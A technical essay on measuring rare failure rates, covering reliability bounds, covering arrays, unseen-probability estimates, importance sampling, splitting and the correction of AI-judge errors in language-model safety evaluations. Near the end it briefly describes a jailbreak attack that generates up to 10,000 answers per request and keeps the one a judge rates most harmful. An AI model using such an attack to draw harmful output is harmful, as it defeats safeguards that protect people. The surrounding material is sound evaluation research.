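In a Bayesian analysis, the evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing her beliefs about p before testing, and updates it with the results. If she considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, the 95% bound after N clean runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/(N+1)), almost the same as the earlier bound. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives a bound of about 1.9/N.

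Under the uniform prior, after N clean runs, the next M are all clean with probability (N + 1)/(N + M + 1), so the chance that the next N are also clean is about one half. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini show that for continuous operation, an observer with no useful prior knowledge who has seen t hours without failure should give even odds on another t hours without failure. To give even odds on a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see a billion failure-free hours.

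Priors that look equally reasonable can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose two evaluators each give a 50% probability that a model never fails. For the case where it can fail, the first considers all failure rates equally likely, while the second is sure that the rate is one in 100,000. After 1,000 clean runs, the first is 99.9% confident that the model never fails, while the second is only 50.2% confident. The test rules out high failure rates, which made up most of the first evaluator's alternatives, but it can hardly distinguish a rate of zero from one in 100,000.

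Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that is required to have a median time to failure of a million hours and has run for 1,000 hours without failing. Under one of their example priors, an observer can conclude that the program meets the requirement only if, before the test, they already gave it a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours. The test raises this chance to 50%. Nearly all the confidence comes from the prior, so the prior needs its own evidence.

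### Ultra-high reliability

Engineers had this argument about aircraft software decades before language models. A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini argued that no available method could show that complex software met such requirements before it had been used extensively. In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

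Both papers considered the obvious ways around this, one of which is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them reduces the failure rate less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend for one program and found that removing the last bug that needed fixing would take 340,000 years.

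Another way is to run three separately written versions of a program and take the majority output. If each fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent. Littlewood and Strigini note that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same objection applies to multiplying a language model's failure rate by the miss rate of the filter that checks its answers.

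Butler and Finelli allow an exception to their argument for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. At one input per day in use and a tenth of a second per test, their testing time of 1.14 million years falls to 1.32 years. They considered this irrelevant to flight control, which handles ten or more inputs per second. Language models suit mass testing better, because an evaluator can run many copies at once and needn't reproduce the timing of a physical process. Three million runs with short answers are affordable for a large developer. A bound of one in a billion takes three billion runs, slightly more than the number of messages sent in a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, and someone would have to judge every answer.

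Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the debate after twenty years. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt became whether the test equipment and the means of judging correct behaviour could be trusted. They also rejected the common reading that their earlier paper set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

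Engineers disagreed about what to do when the evidence is insufficient. Some experts considered probabilities for design faults pointless and wanted better engineering practice, while others cited the argument to defend certifying software without numbers. Littlewood and Strigini replied that even choosing between engineering practices depends on which one makes accidents less likely. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical systems, while conceding that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

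Designers can also rely less on the software. In 1993, guidelines for the British nuclear industry ruled out assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic, failure-free tests support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

### Coverage of feature combinations

Evaluators also describe a test by its coverage, which can refer to feature combinations, probability or types of failure. A test that covers one of these well may cover the others poorly.

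The 20 yes/no features of the running example form 1,140 groups of three. Each group has eight possible settings, for a total of 9,120 three-way settings. One test includes 1,140 of them, one from each group. A covering array is a list of tests that includes every setting of every group of t features at least once. Hiess and Kampel (2025) proved in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* that three-way coverage of 20 binary features requires at least 18 tests. Mathematicians had known of an 18-test array for decades, but ruling out 17 took almost 512 days of computation.

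These 18 tests include every trigger that depends on three features or fewer, so they expose any such failure that always occurs when its trigger is present. Random testing does nearly as well but needs more runs, with 91 giving at least a 95% probability of including all 9,120 settings. Neither kind of test helps much with the 17-feature trigger. If its 17 required answers are equally likely to be any combination, the 18 tests have at most about a 1 in 7,300 chance of hitting it. Covering all 17-way settings takes at least 131,072 tests. A test set can therefore have 100% three-way coverage and still miss every failure in the example.

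The case for covering arrays rests on evidence that software failures usually depend on few factors. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data-management system and compared them with earlier studies. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in recalled medical devices, and the most complex flaw required four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Pairwise tests did less well on planning software for a NASA spacecraft, where they found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

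NIST, the American standards institute where Kuhn works, states in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that if all failures involve t or fewer factors, testing all t-way combinations is in some sense equivalent to testing everything. It adds that this doesn't guarantee finding all defects. For a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10²⁰ possible combinations, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs.

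This evidence is biased towards failures that somebody noticed and explained. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, only 109 had reports with enough information to count the conditions. Engineers may never reproduce a failure that needs 17 conditions, and the count would then omit it. However, Kuhn and colleagues expected failures in released products to be more complex than those in software still in development, and did not find this. Some famous accidents also had simple triggers. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because of a single condition, a horizontal velocity above the range its older software had encountered on Ariane 4.

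None of these studies concerned language models. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing of deep learning systems makes the same assumption about low-order interactions. The assumption is harder to define for these systems because a conventional program has a list of inputs, while an evaluator has to invent the features of a prompt. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, shows how the choice of features affects what coverage guarantees. If the tester treats the complete image variant as one factor and the complete text variant as another, two-way coverage requires every combination of the two. If she splits each variant into a type of alteration and its strength, two-way coverage takes far fewer tests but guarantees less. Coverage excludes any feature she did not think of, such as an unusual phrase.

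Some testers instead measure coverage inside the network, by counting the artificial neurons that the tests activate. *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence that increasing this coverage doesn't necessarily reveal more defects.

### Coverage of probability

Feature coverage gives a rare combination the same weight as a common one. To know how much of actual use the tests have reached, an evaluator can sort situations into types and estimate the total probability of the types she has not seen. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If f₁ types appear exactly once in N independent runs, the estimate of the unseen probability is

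f₁/N.

To see why, let pᵢ be the probability of type i. The expected number of types that appear exactly once is Σ N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Dividing by N gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1), which is the expected unseen probability after N − 1 runs. For N runs, the estimate is therefore too high on average, by at most 1/N.

Suppose that 10,000 sampled requests include 120 types that appear once and 40 that appear twice. The estimated unseen probability is 120/10,000, or 1.2%, so about one new request in 83 will be of a type that the test did not include. An approximate standard error, with f₂ for the number of types seen twice, is

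√(f₁(1 − f₁/N) + 2f₂) / N,

which is 0.14 percentage points here and gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.9% to 1.5%. This approximation requires f₁ to be reasonably large. In 2000, David McAllester and Robert Schapire proved an error bound that holds for every distribution. Its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but at 10,000 runs it is still several percentage points, more than the estimate itself.

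A second sample gives a tighter guarantee. The evaluator lists the types found in the first 10,000 requests, draws another 10,000 and counts those whose type is not on the list. Each request's type is either on the fixed list or not, so the Clopper-Pearson interval applies. If 120 have unlisted types, the interval for the share of all requests with unlisted types runs from 1.0% to 1.4%.

Unseen probability can be higher or lower than the failure rate. If every cell of the running example is its own type, 10,000 uniform runs leave 99% of the probability unseen, but if none of those runs fails, they show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.03%. An evaluator who sorts requests into ten broad topics will soon see all ten, and the estimated unseen probability will fall to zero even if each topic contains untested prompts that cause failures. Unseen probability is an upper bound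 on the failure rate only if one passed test shows that a whole type is safe, which is rarely true of a language model with random outputs.

### Coverage of failure types

The same method can estimate how often new types of failure will appear. Suppose a million runs produce 40 failures, which the judge sorts by cause. Five types appear once, two appear twice and the rest appear more often. The estimated probability that the next run fails in a new way is five in a million, with a standard error of about three in a million. This is roughly the failure rate that would remain if developers completely fixed every type they had seen without breaking anything else.

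The combined probability of the unseen types doesn't determine how many there are. The five in a million could belong to 50 types that each occur once in ten million runs, or to five billion types that each occur once in 10¹⁵. In both cases, about five of these types would turn up once in the test.

No analysis of the results can remove this ambiguity. If a billion new failure types with a combined probability of one in a billion per run were added to any system, a million runs would have at most a 0.1% chance of encountering any of them. At least 99.9% of such tests would therefore give the same results as without the new types. The same is true for any number of added types with that combined probability, so no method can give a finite upper limit on the number of failure types with 95% confidence for every possible system.

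The statistician Anne Chao showed in 1984 that the expected number of unseen types is at least about f₁²/(2f₂), which is roughly six in this example. An upper limit requires an assumption about how rare a type can be. If every type has a probability of at least one in 100 million per run, a total unseen probability of five in a million allows at most 500 unseen types. The test cannot confirm that minimum, and experience with conventional software suggests that it may be very low. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

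## Theory of adaptive sampling and reweighting

The bounds above assume that the evaluator draws every test from the same distribution, regardless of earlier results. In adaptive sampling, she uses those results to choose later tests. When failures are rare, nearly every test passes, so the benefit depends on how much she can learn from a pass.

### What a passed test reveals

Repeated halving with pooled tests finds a single failing cell in 20 tests because positive and negative results both narrow the search. If only one cell fails, the evaluator can also fix all 20 tests in advance instead of adapting. Each test pools the cells where one particular feature is "yes", so its result shows the failing cell's value for that feature. With eight failing cells, nearly all of these fixed tests would be positive and provide little information, but repeated halving would still work.

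Point tests give no such help before the first failure, even if the failures follow a pattern. Until a test fails, any rule for choosing the next cell produces a single sequence of cells, which the evaluator could have written down before she began.

After finding the first failure, the evaluator can switch that cell's features one at a time. If the eight failing cells share one trigger on 17 features, this reveals all eight in 20 more runs. She has then used about 131,092 runs on average, compared with 2.85 million for random draws. If the failing cells are scattered, the 20 runs usually all pass, and she learns only that this failure is isolated.

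A passed test can also be informative if the evaluator knows something about the shape of the failures. Suppose a system fails on every prompt longer than some unknown length between 1 and 1,000 words. If it passes at 500 words, it also passes on all shorter prompts, so the evaluator can find the limit in ten runs by halving the remaining range each time. Ten evenly spaced lengths chosen in advance would only narrow the limit to a range of about 90 words. A graded result, such as a risk score, also helps, because a cell that passes with a high score may be closer to a failure than one that passes with a low score. Without a score, a known shape or some failures to start from, adaptive point testing is no better than testing a list of points chosen in advance.

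### Adaptive measurements with noise

Adapting is also useful when measurements are noisy, because an experimenter can repeat measurements where there seems to be a signal. In the theory, k of N numbers are non-zero with amplitude μ, and each measurement has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, studied pooled measurements whose squared weights add up to at most 1. A measurement spread over the whole list gives each entry a weight of only 1/√N, so it seems wasteful to keep measuring entries that are probably zero. An experimenter might use half of her m measurements to find the non-zero entries and the other half to measure those entries accurately. If she always found them, her average squared error would shrink by a factor of the order of k/N. The three mathematicians proved that no strategy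 achieves this for every sparse signal. In the worst case, for k below N/2,

(1/N) E‖x̂ − x‖² ≥ C k/m,

where x̂ is the estimate and C is at least 1/33. Fixed random measurements already come within a logarithmic factor of this limit. The hardest signals have amplitudes around √(N/m), so weak that the experimenter runs out of measurements by the time she has located them. If each entry is independently non-zero with probability k/N and the amplitude equals √(N/m), any list of non-zero positions she draws up contains at least k/2 errors on average. With a million cells and 200 measurements, √(N/m) is about 72 times the noise.

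Adaptivity can help a great deal when signals are stronger. Arias-Castro and colleagues simulated a list of 512 entries, only one of them non-zero, and used 64 measurements to locate that entry and another 64 to estimate its value. Once the entry's amplitude passed a critical level, the error fell rapidly towards what the last 64 measurements would give if the position had been known from the start.

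*Compressive Binary Search* (Davenport and Arias-Castro, 2012) analysed a method that finds a single non-zero entry by repeated halving with noisy measurements. The method uses about half of the measurements on the first choice between halves, a quarter on the second and so on, because early measurements cover the most entries and so put the least weight on each. For 4,096 entries and 256 measurements, the formulas without their constants give a necessary amplitude of 6.3, compared with 11.5 for measurements fixed in advance. Simulations showed about the same ratio.

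The gains are clearer for point measurements. *Distilled Sensing* (Haupt, Castro and Nowak, 2010) analyses a procedure of the same name, in which the experimenter has a fixed total precision, equal to one unit per entry, and can divide it as she likes. Assuming that the non-zero entries are positive, she first measures every entry crudely and discards those with negative readings. This removes about half of the zeros but few of the non-zero entries. She then uses the next part of her precision to measure the remaining entries, and repeats the process. Six rounds are enough even for a million entries. In a simulation with 128 non-zero entries among 16,384, the procedure worked well at a squared amplitude of 8, where measuring each entry once did poorly, and both methods worked at a squared amplitude of 20.

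The table gives the results by task, without constants. The first row shows the average squared error, and the other rows show the amplitude each method needs. The figure for detection with fixed measurements applies when there are far fewer than √N non-zero entries.

| Task | Measurements | Fixed in advance | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate all entries, worst case | Pooled | (k/m) log N | At least k/m |
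| Locate a single non-zero entry | Pooled | √((N/m) log N) | √((N/m) log log N) |
| Locate nearly all non-zero entries | Point, total precision N | √(log N) | Any amplitude that grows with N, however slowly |
| Detect whether any entry is non-zero | Point, total precision N | √(log N) | A constant |

The last two rows are of little use for finding rare failures in a large test space, because distilled sensing measures every cell at least once and takes about 2N measurements in total. Castro (2012), in *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation*, gives a limit for any total precision m. To detect a signal with false alarms and misses adding up to at most ε, an experimenter needs

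μ ≥ √( (2N/(km)) ln(1/(2ε)) ).

For eight failing cells with an amplitude of 1 and ε = 5%, this means at least 604,000 units of precision. Adaptivity therefore doesn't remove the factor N/k, which is the inverse of the failure rate and equals 131,072 here. A known pattern among the non-zero entries doesn't lower the limit either, provided that every entry is equally likely to be non-zero. Castro explains that detection requires finding only one non-zero entry, so clues about where the others lie help little. The theory's assumptions are also more favorable than practice, because they let an experimenter use a thousandth of a unit of precision on an entry, whereas an evaluator cannot perform a thousandth of a run.

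### Importance sampling

An evaluator who has some idea of where failures lie can sample there more often and correct for it afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x under the stated distribution, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. If outputs are random, x can stand for an input together with its output. For any proposal Q that gives every failing x with P(x) > 0 a positive probability,

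p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) · f(x) P(x)/Q(x).

The second sum is an average over draws from Q. The evaluator therefore draws n situations from Q, gives each failure the weight w = P/Q, adds up the weights and divides by n. This is importance sampling. The estimate is unbiased, with variance

(1/n) [ Σ f(x) P(x)²/Q(x) − p² ].

The variance is zero if Q(x) = f(x)P(x)/p, the distribution of situations given that a failure occurs. Every draw from this proposal fails and has weight p, so a single run would give the exact answer. However, the evaluator would already need to know p and every failing situation to write this proposal down, so in practice she looks for a proposal close to it.

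Suppose she suspects the right 17 features in the running example and sets each of them to "yes" with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The system now fails in about one run out of six, and each failure has weight (0.5/0.9)¹⁷, about 0.000046. Estimating the failure rate within 10% takes about 500 runs instead of 13.1 million. If she also sets the other three features to "yes" with probability 0.9, the system fails just as often, but the failures have different weights because some of the eight failing cells are now much rarer than others. The same accuracy then takes about 12,750 runs. A proposal should therefore change the probabilities of only those features that affect whether the system fails.

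Sampling from a proposal can give a worse estimate than sampling without one. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. Yang and colleagues point out that the weight for a long text is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences accumulate. If the ratios are independent and each squared ratio averages 1.05, the squared weight averages about 131 for a text of 100 tokens.

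### How many samples are enough

*Effective sample size* measures how evenly the weights are spread:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Ten failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one has a weight of 100 and the other nine have a weight of 1 each, the effective size is 1.2, because the estimate depends almost entirely on a single run.

When estimating a failure rate, the evaluator should compute the effective sample size by summing over only the failing runs. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) instead considers the complete sample, and relates its effective size to the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the target distribution is from the proposal. The average squared weight under the proposal equals this divergence plus one, and the effective size is roughly the number of runs divided by that average. For the evaluator's proposal on 17 features, the average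 squared weight is about 35 million, so 500 runs are a poor sample of ordinary situations. They can still be useful for estimating the failure rate, which depends only on failing situations, because those all have the same weight.

In *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis showed that importance sampling needs about e^D samples, where D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a failure rate, D is the average of ln(Q*(x)/Q(x)) over failing situations, where Q* is the zero-variance proposal. For direct sampling, e^D is 1/p, or 131,072 in the running example. It is 6 for the proposal that changes 17 features and 28 for the one that changes all 20. An estimate begins to be meaningful at these sample sizes, but 10% accuracy takes many more samples.

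*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) quotes the underlying bounds. If all failures have the same weight and the evaluator uses only e^(D−t) samples, then for any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that the estimate reaches a fraction 1 − δ of the true rate is at most e^(−t/2). A test with too few samples therefore nearly always underestimates the failure rate.

*Defensive mixing* limits the damage from a bad proposal Q. The evaluator draws from the original distribution P with probability λ and from Q otherwise. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, as Hesterberg (1995) notes in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. With λ = 0.1, the evaluator needs at most ten times as many runs as direct sampling, however bad Q is. If Q is good, mixing adds few runs, about an eighth more for the proposal on 17 features.

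### A missed failure mode

Suppose a system can fail in two unrelated ways, each with probability 0.00001, so the total failure probability p is 0.00002. The evaluator knows only about the first. Her proposal distribution produces it in half of all runs but gives the second a probability of 0.00000001. Each failure has a weight of 0.00002 if it is of the first kind and 1,000 if it is of the second.

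A batch of 1,000 runs contains about 500 failures of the first kind and has a probability of 0.00001 of containing one of the second kind. In 99,999 batches out of 100,000, the evaluator reports a failure rate of about 0.00001, half the true value, with a standard error of 3% of the estimate. The effective sample size of the failures equals their number, so neither it nor the standard error shows that the second kind is missing.

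The remaining batch contains a failure with a weight of 1,000. Divided by 1,000 runs, this failure adds 1 to the estimate, so the evaluator reports that the system fails almost every time. The average estimate over all batches equals the true failure rate, as expected from the theory. The estimate's true standard deviation is 0.0032, about 10,000 times the value calculated from a typical batch.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general weakness in stopping importance sampling when the estimated variance looks small. For any tolerance, this check will probably pass by some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, not on the target, the proposal or the quantity being estimated. They expect the same weakness in any check that itself relies on an accurate importance-sampling estimate.

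Defensive mixing with λ = 0.1 raises the probability of sampling the second mode to about one in a million per run. A batch of 1,000 still misses it 99.9% of the time, and the occasional hit gives an estimate about 500 times too high, rather than 50,000 times too high. Direct sampling would do better here, with a 95% chance of finding the second mode within 300,000 runs. The evaluator can also calculate weights for failures that users or red teams have found, without sampling them herself. A weight of 1,000 would mean that her proposal undersamples that kind of failure.

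### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the 1990s, learns a proposal from the failures it finds. It chooses the member of some manageable family of distributions that is closest to the zero-variance proposal Q*, in the sense of minimising

Σ Q*(x) ln Q*(x) − Σ Q*(x) ln Q(x).

The first sum doesn't depend on Q, so the method only has to minimise the second term, the cross-entropy. If Q draws each feature independently, the cross-entropy is lowest when the probability of each value equals its frequency among failures. This leads to the following algorithm.

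1. Start with Q equal to the original distribution P.
2. Draw a batch of situations from Q, run the system and judge the results.
3. Give each failure the weight P/Q. For every feature, set the new probability of each value to that value's share of the total weight.
4. Blend the new probabilities with the old ones, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Draw a fresh batch from the final proposal, usually with defensive mixing, and calculate the importance-sampling estimate.

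The weights in step 3 correct for the fact that later batches favour some failures over others. The blending in step 4 keeps Q from narrowing too quickly. Without it, if the first batch with a failure contained exactly one, Q would put all its probability on that cell. Every later run would fail with weight 1/1,048,576, and the evaluator would report an eighth of the true rate with an error bar of zero.

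If the first batch contains no failures, step 3 has no failures to use. In the version that Kim and colleagues applied to arithmetic problems, the proposal then stays the same and the next batch is another direct sample. With batches of 1,000, the running example takes about 132 batches on average to produce a first failure. Until then the method is equivalent to direct sampling, and if the rounds run out first, it ends with the proposal it started with.

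A graded score solves this problem. The earlier risk score counts the "yes" answers in a cell, and a cell fails at 18 or more. The evaluator can update the proposal from the highest-scoring cells in the batch without waiting for failures. Cells that score 13 or more make up 13% of draws, and each feature is "yes" in 68% of them. If the next batch draws each "yes" with that probability, 2.5% of draws fail, about 120 times as many as before. If failures were still too rare, the evaluator could raise the cutoff of 13 step by step.

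Even with plenty of failures, the family of proposals may not be able to fit them. If the system fails when 17 features are all "yes" and also when the same 17 are all "no", each feature is "yes" in exactly half of the failures. The best proposal with independent features is then the original uniform draw, and the method gains nothing. In practice the result would probably be worse, because the first failure would be of one kind, the update would favour that kind, and the other would become a missed mode.

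### Splitting

Splitting also uses a graded score, but it needs no proposal. Let s be the score, let failure mean s ≥ L_K, and choose increasing levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K. A sample that reaches one level must have reached all lower ones, so

p = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

The evaluator draws samples from the original distribution and records the share that reach L₁. She discards the rest, copies the survivors to restore the original number, and randomly changes the copies in a way that preserves the distribution above L₁. She then records the share that reach L₂, and so on. Multiplying the shares gives the estimate.

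Suppose there are six levels and one sample in ten passes each, so that p is one in a million. With 1,000 samples per level, the squared relative error of each estimated share is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. If the levels are independent, these errors add up to about 0.054, which gives a relative error of about 23% for p. This takes 6,000 samples, while direct sampling needs about 18 million for the same accuracy. With only two levels of one in 1,000 each, the same 6,000 samples would give an error of more than 80%.

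The real savings are smaller because the copies begin as duplicates. If they never changed, the 1,000 samples would include only about 100 different ones after the first level, ten after the second and one after the third. The evaluator may have to change each one many times to make the copies reasonably independent, and checking whether a changed copy is still above the level usually takes a run. With 20 changes per copy, the example takes about 100,000 runs, still far fewer than 18 million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that an idealised version of splitting is unbiased, but that this guarantee weakens if the random changes preserve only an approximation of the right distribution.

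When a system produces its output step by step, the evaluator can copy unfinished outputs and let chance make the copies diverge. A sample with weight w becomes r copies with weight w/r each, so the total weight stays the same. Liu and colleagues, who use a method of this type called Weighted Ensemble, sort unfinished texts into groups by score and redistribute the copies among them. They prove that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, but that its variance depends on them. For large samples, each group contributes

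(π²/α)(U + V)

at each stage. Here π is the group's probability, α is its share of the samples, U is the uncertainty that the next stretch of text adds, and V measures how much the texts in the group differ in their chance of eventually failing. A good score groups together texts with similar prospects.

The ideal score is the probability that an unfinished text goes on to fail. Yang and colleagues observe that this probability is p itself before the first token, so calculating the score would already solve the original problem. The evaluator therefore has to use a substitute. A yes/no judgement of the finished text is not enough, because it gives every passing text the same score, which leaves no intermediate levels and reduces splitting to direct sampling.

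A misleading score can make the evaluator miss a whole mode of failure. Suppose half of all failures develop from texts that look harmless, and so score low, until the last sentence. If the evaluator discards low-scoring texts, she will never see these failures, and her estimate will be half the true rate. If she keeps a few low-scoring texts and gives them correspondingly larger weights, her estimate will be right on average, but most tests will still miss these failures and give too low an estimate.

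## How judge errors and random outputs affect the estimates

Sparse recovery and rare-event sampling work best when measurements contain little noise. Language model evaluations can be noisy because the judge can mislabel an output and the model can give a different output each time it runs on the same prompt.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Let h be the share of failures that the judge catches, and b its false-flag rate, the share of good outputs that it labels as failures. If p is the true failure rate, the judge flags an expected share of runs equal to

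g = hp + b(1 − p).

In the running example, about 7.6 of every million runs fail. A judge with h = 90% and b = 0.1% flags about 6.9 of those failures and 1,000 good outputs. An evaluator who trusts this judge reports a failure rate 132 times the true rate, and 99.3% of the flagged outputs are good.

If she knows both error rates, she can solve the equation for p:

p = (g − b)/(h − b).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. It removes the bias but not the chance variation in the number of false flags. In the example, the corrected estimate averages 7.6 per million with a standard error of 35 per million, so about 41% of such tests would give a negative estimate. Measuring the rate to within 10% would take 2.1 billion runs, compared with 13.1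 million for a perfect judge. When false flags greatly outnumber failures, the number of runs needed grows with 1/p² instead of 1/p, so measuring a failure rate ten times lower takes a hundred times as many runs.

This assumes that the evaluator knows b exactly. In practice, people have to label some good outputs to estimate it. With 10,000 labels, the standard error of b is 316 per million, 41 times the failure rate. Estimating the failure rate to within 10% would take about 2.1 billion labels, whereas estimating it without a judge would take 13.1 million human labels.

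Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, derive when a judge is worth using in a test of whether the failure rate is below a tolerance α. Even with an unlimited supply of judged outputs, a judge that people calibrate on a small sample beats using that sample alone only if

(h − b)² > [α²h(1 − h)/p + (1 − α)²b(1 − b)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)].

If α is close to p and both are small, this becomes approximately b < p·h(2h − 1). For a judge that catches 90% of failures, the false-flag rate must be below 0.72 times the failure rate, or about 5.5 per million in the example. Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximations may lose precision for rare failures, so the bound is only a rough guide.

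*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses the denominator of the correction, J = h − b, as a measure of judge quality and shows that corrected estimates become unstable when J is small. But a high J doesn't guarantee a stable estimate of a rare failure. In the running example, J is 0.899, close to its maximum of 1.

A judge's error rates also differ between target models. On a set of biology questions, Fiedler found that one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Applying one model's calibration to both can reverse which looks better. When failures are rare, even a tiny difference in error rates can cause this reversal. If retraining a model raised the judge's false-flag rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, the flagged share would rise by 100 per million, 13 times the failure rate.

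Researchers already run into this floor when measuring much higher rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar pairs of review comments. In a check, the judge wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%), so the study set the corrected share to zero whenever the judge flagged less than 3.2% of pairs. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three human labels for a film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative. These zero and negative results mean only that the rate was too small for the judge to measure.

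### Measured error rates

Published checks of safety judges mostly find false-flag rates far above 0.1%. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful by majority vote of three human labels. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge with human labels on 500 answers from models that accept audio. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with human labels on 375 answers to requests with images. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 answers. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), an annotator checked 300 texts for sensitive diagnoses.

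| Judge | False flags among good outputs | Misses among failures |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge (Eiras and colleagues) | 22% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma (same test) | 10% | 50% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 (same test) | 12% | 4% |
| WildGuard (same test) | 12% | 2% |
| Judge in *SARSteer* | 13.7% (43 of 314) | 1.6% (3 of 186) |
| Judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9% (12 of 135) | 7.9% (19 of 240) |
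| Judge of sensitive diagnoses | 7.1% (19 of 268) | 0% (0 of 32) |

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports error rates of 3.7% and 9.6% because it divides the number of each kind of error by all 270 answers, rather than by the number of safe or unsafe answers.

In all 43 false flags in *SARSteer*, the model clearly refused, then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested a legitimate alternative, and the judge flagged the answer because of its topic. Safety training presumably makes such answers more common, so false flags would increase as true failures become rarer.

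Judges also differ in which mistake they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge disagreed with human labels on 112 of 900 texts, and only 19 of these were hate speech it had missed.

A judge's error rates also depend on how the target model writes. When Eiras and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers as stories, human labels stayed the same, but the HarmBench judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%.

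Many of these samples have a high share of failures and answers to harmful requests, so the false-flag rates may be much lower on ordinary messages. But samples this small couldn't show that a judge was accurate enough to estimate rare failure rates. Even if Claude Sonnet 4.6 had made no false flags on the 135 good answers, the 95% upper bound on its false-flag rate would have been 2.2%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million labelled good outputs.

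### Checking flagged outputs by hand

If people recheck every flagged output, they remove the false flags without needing to know b. In the running example, the evaluator gets 100 true failures from about 14.6 million runs, instead of the 2.1 billion that the correction requires, but people have to check about 14,700 flagged outputs. This gives an estimate of hp, which is 10% below p here because the judge missed 10% of the failures.

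Checking a judge's flags by hand can change an estimate greatly. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged in attacks on four open models, and only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. Angell and colleagues used the same judge for their results from 10,000 runs per harmful request, but their requests contain no jailbreaks, so the share of false flags may differ.

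One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* generates up to 10,000 answers per request and selects the one a judge rates most harmful. Each additional answer gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless answer by mistake. In one comparison, the attack looked like the most successful before the correction for false flags and the least successful afterwards.

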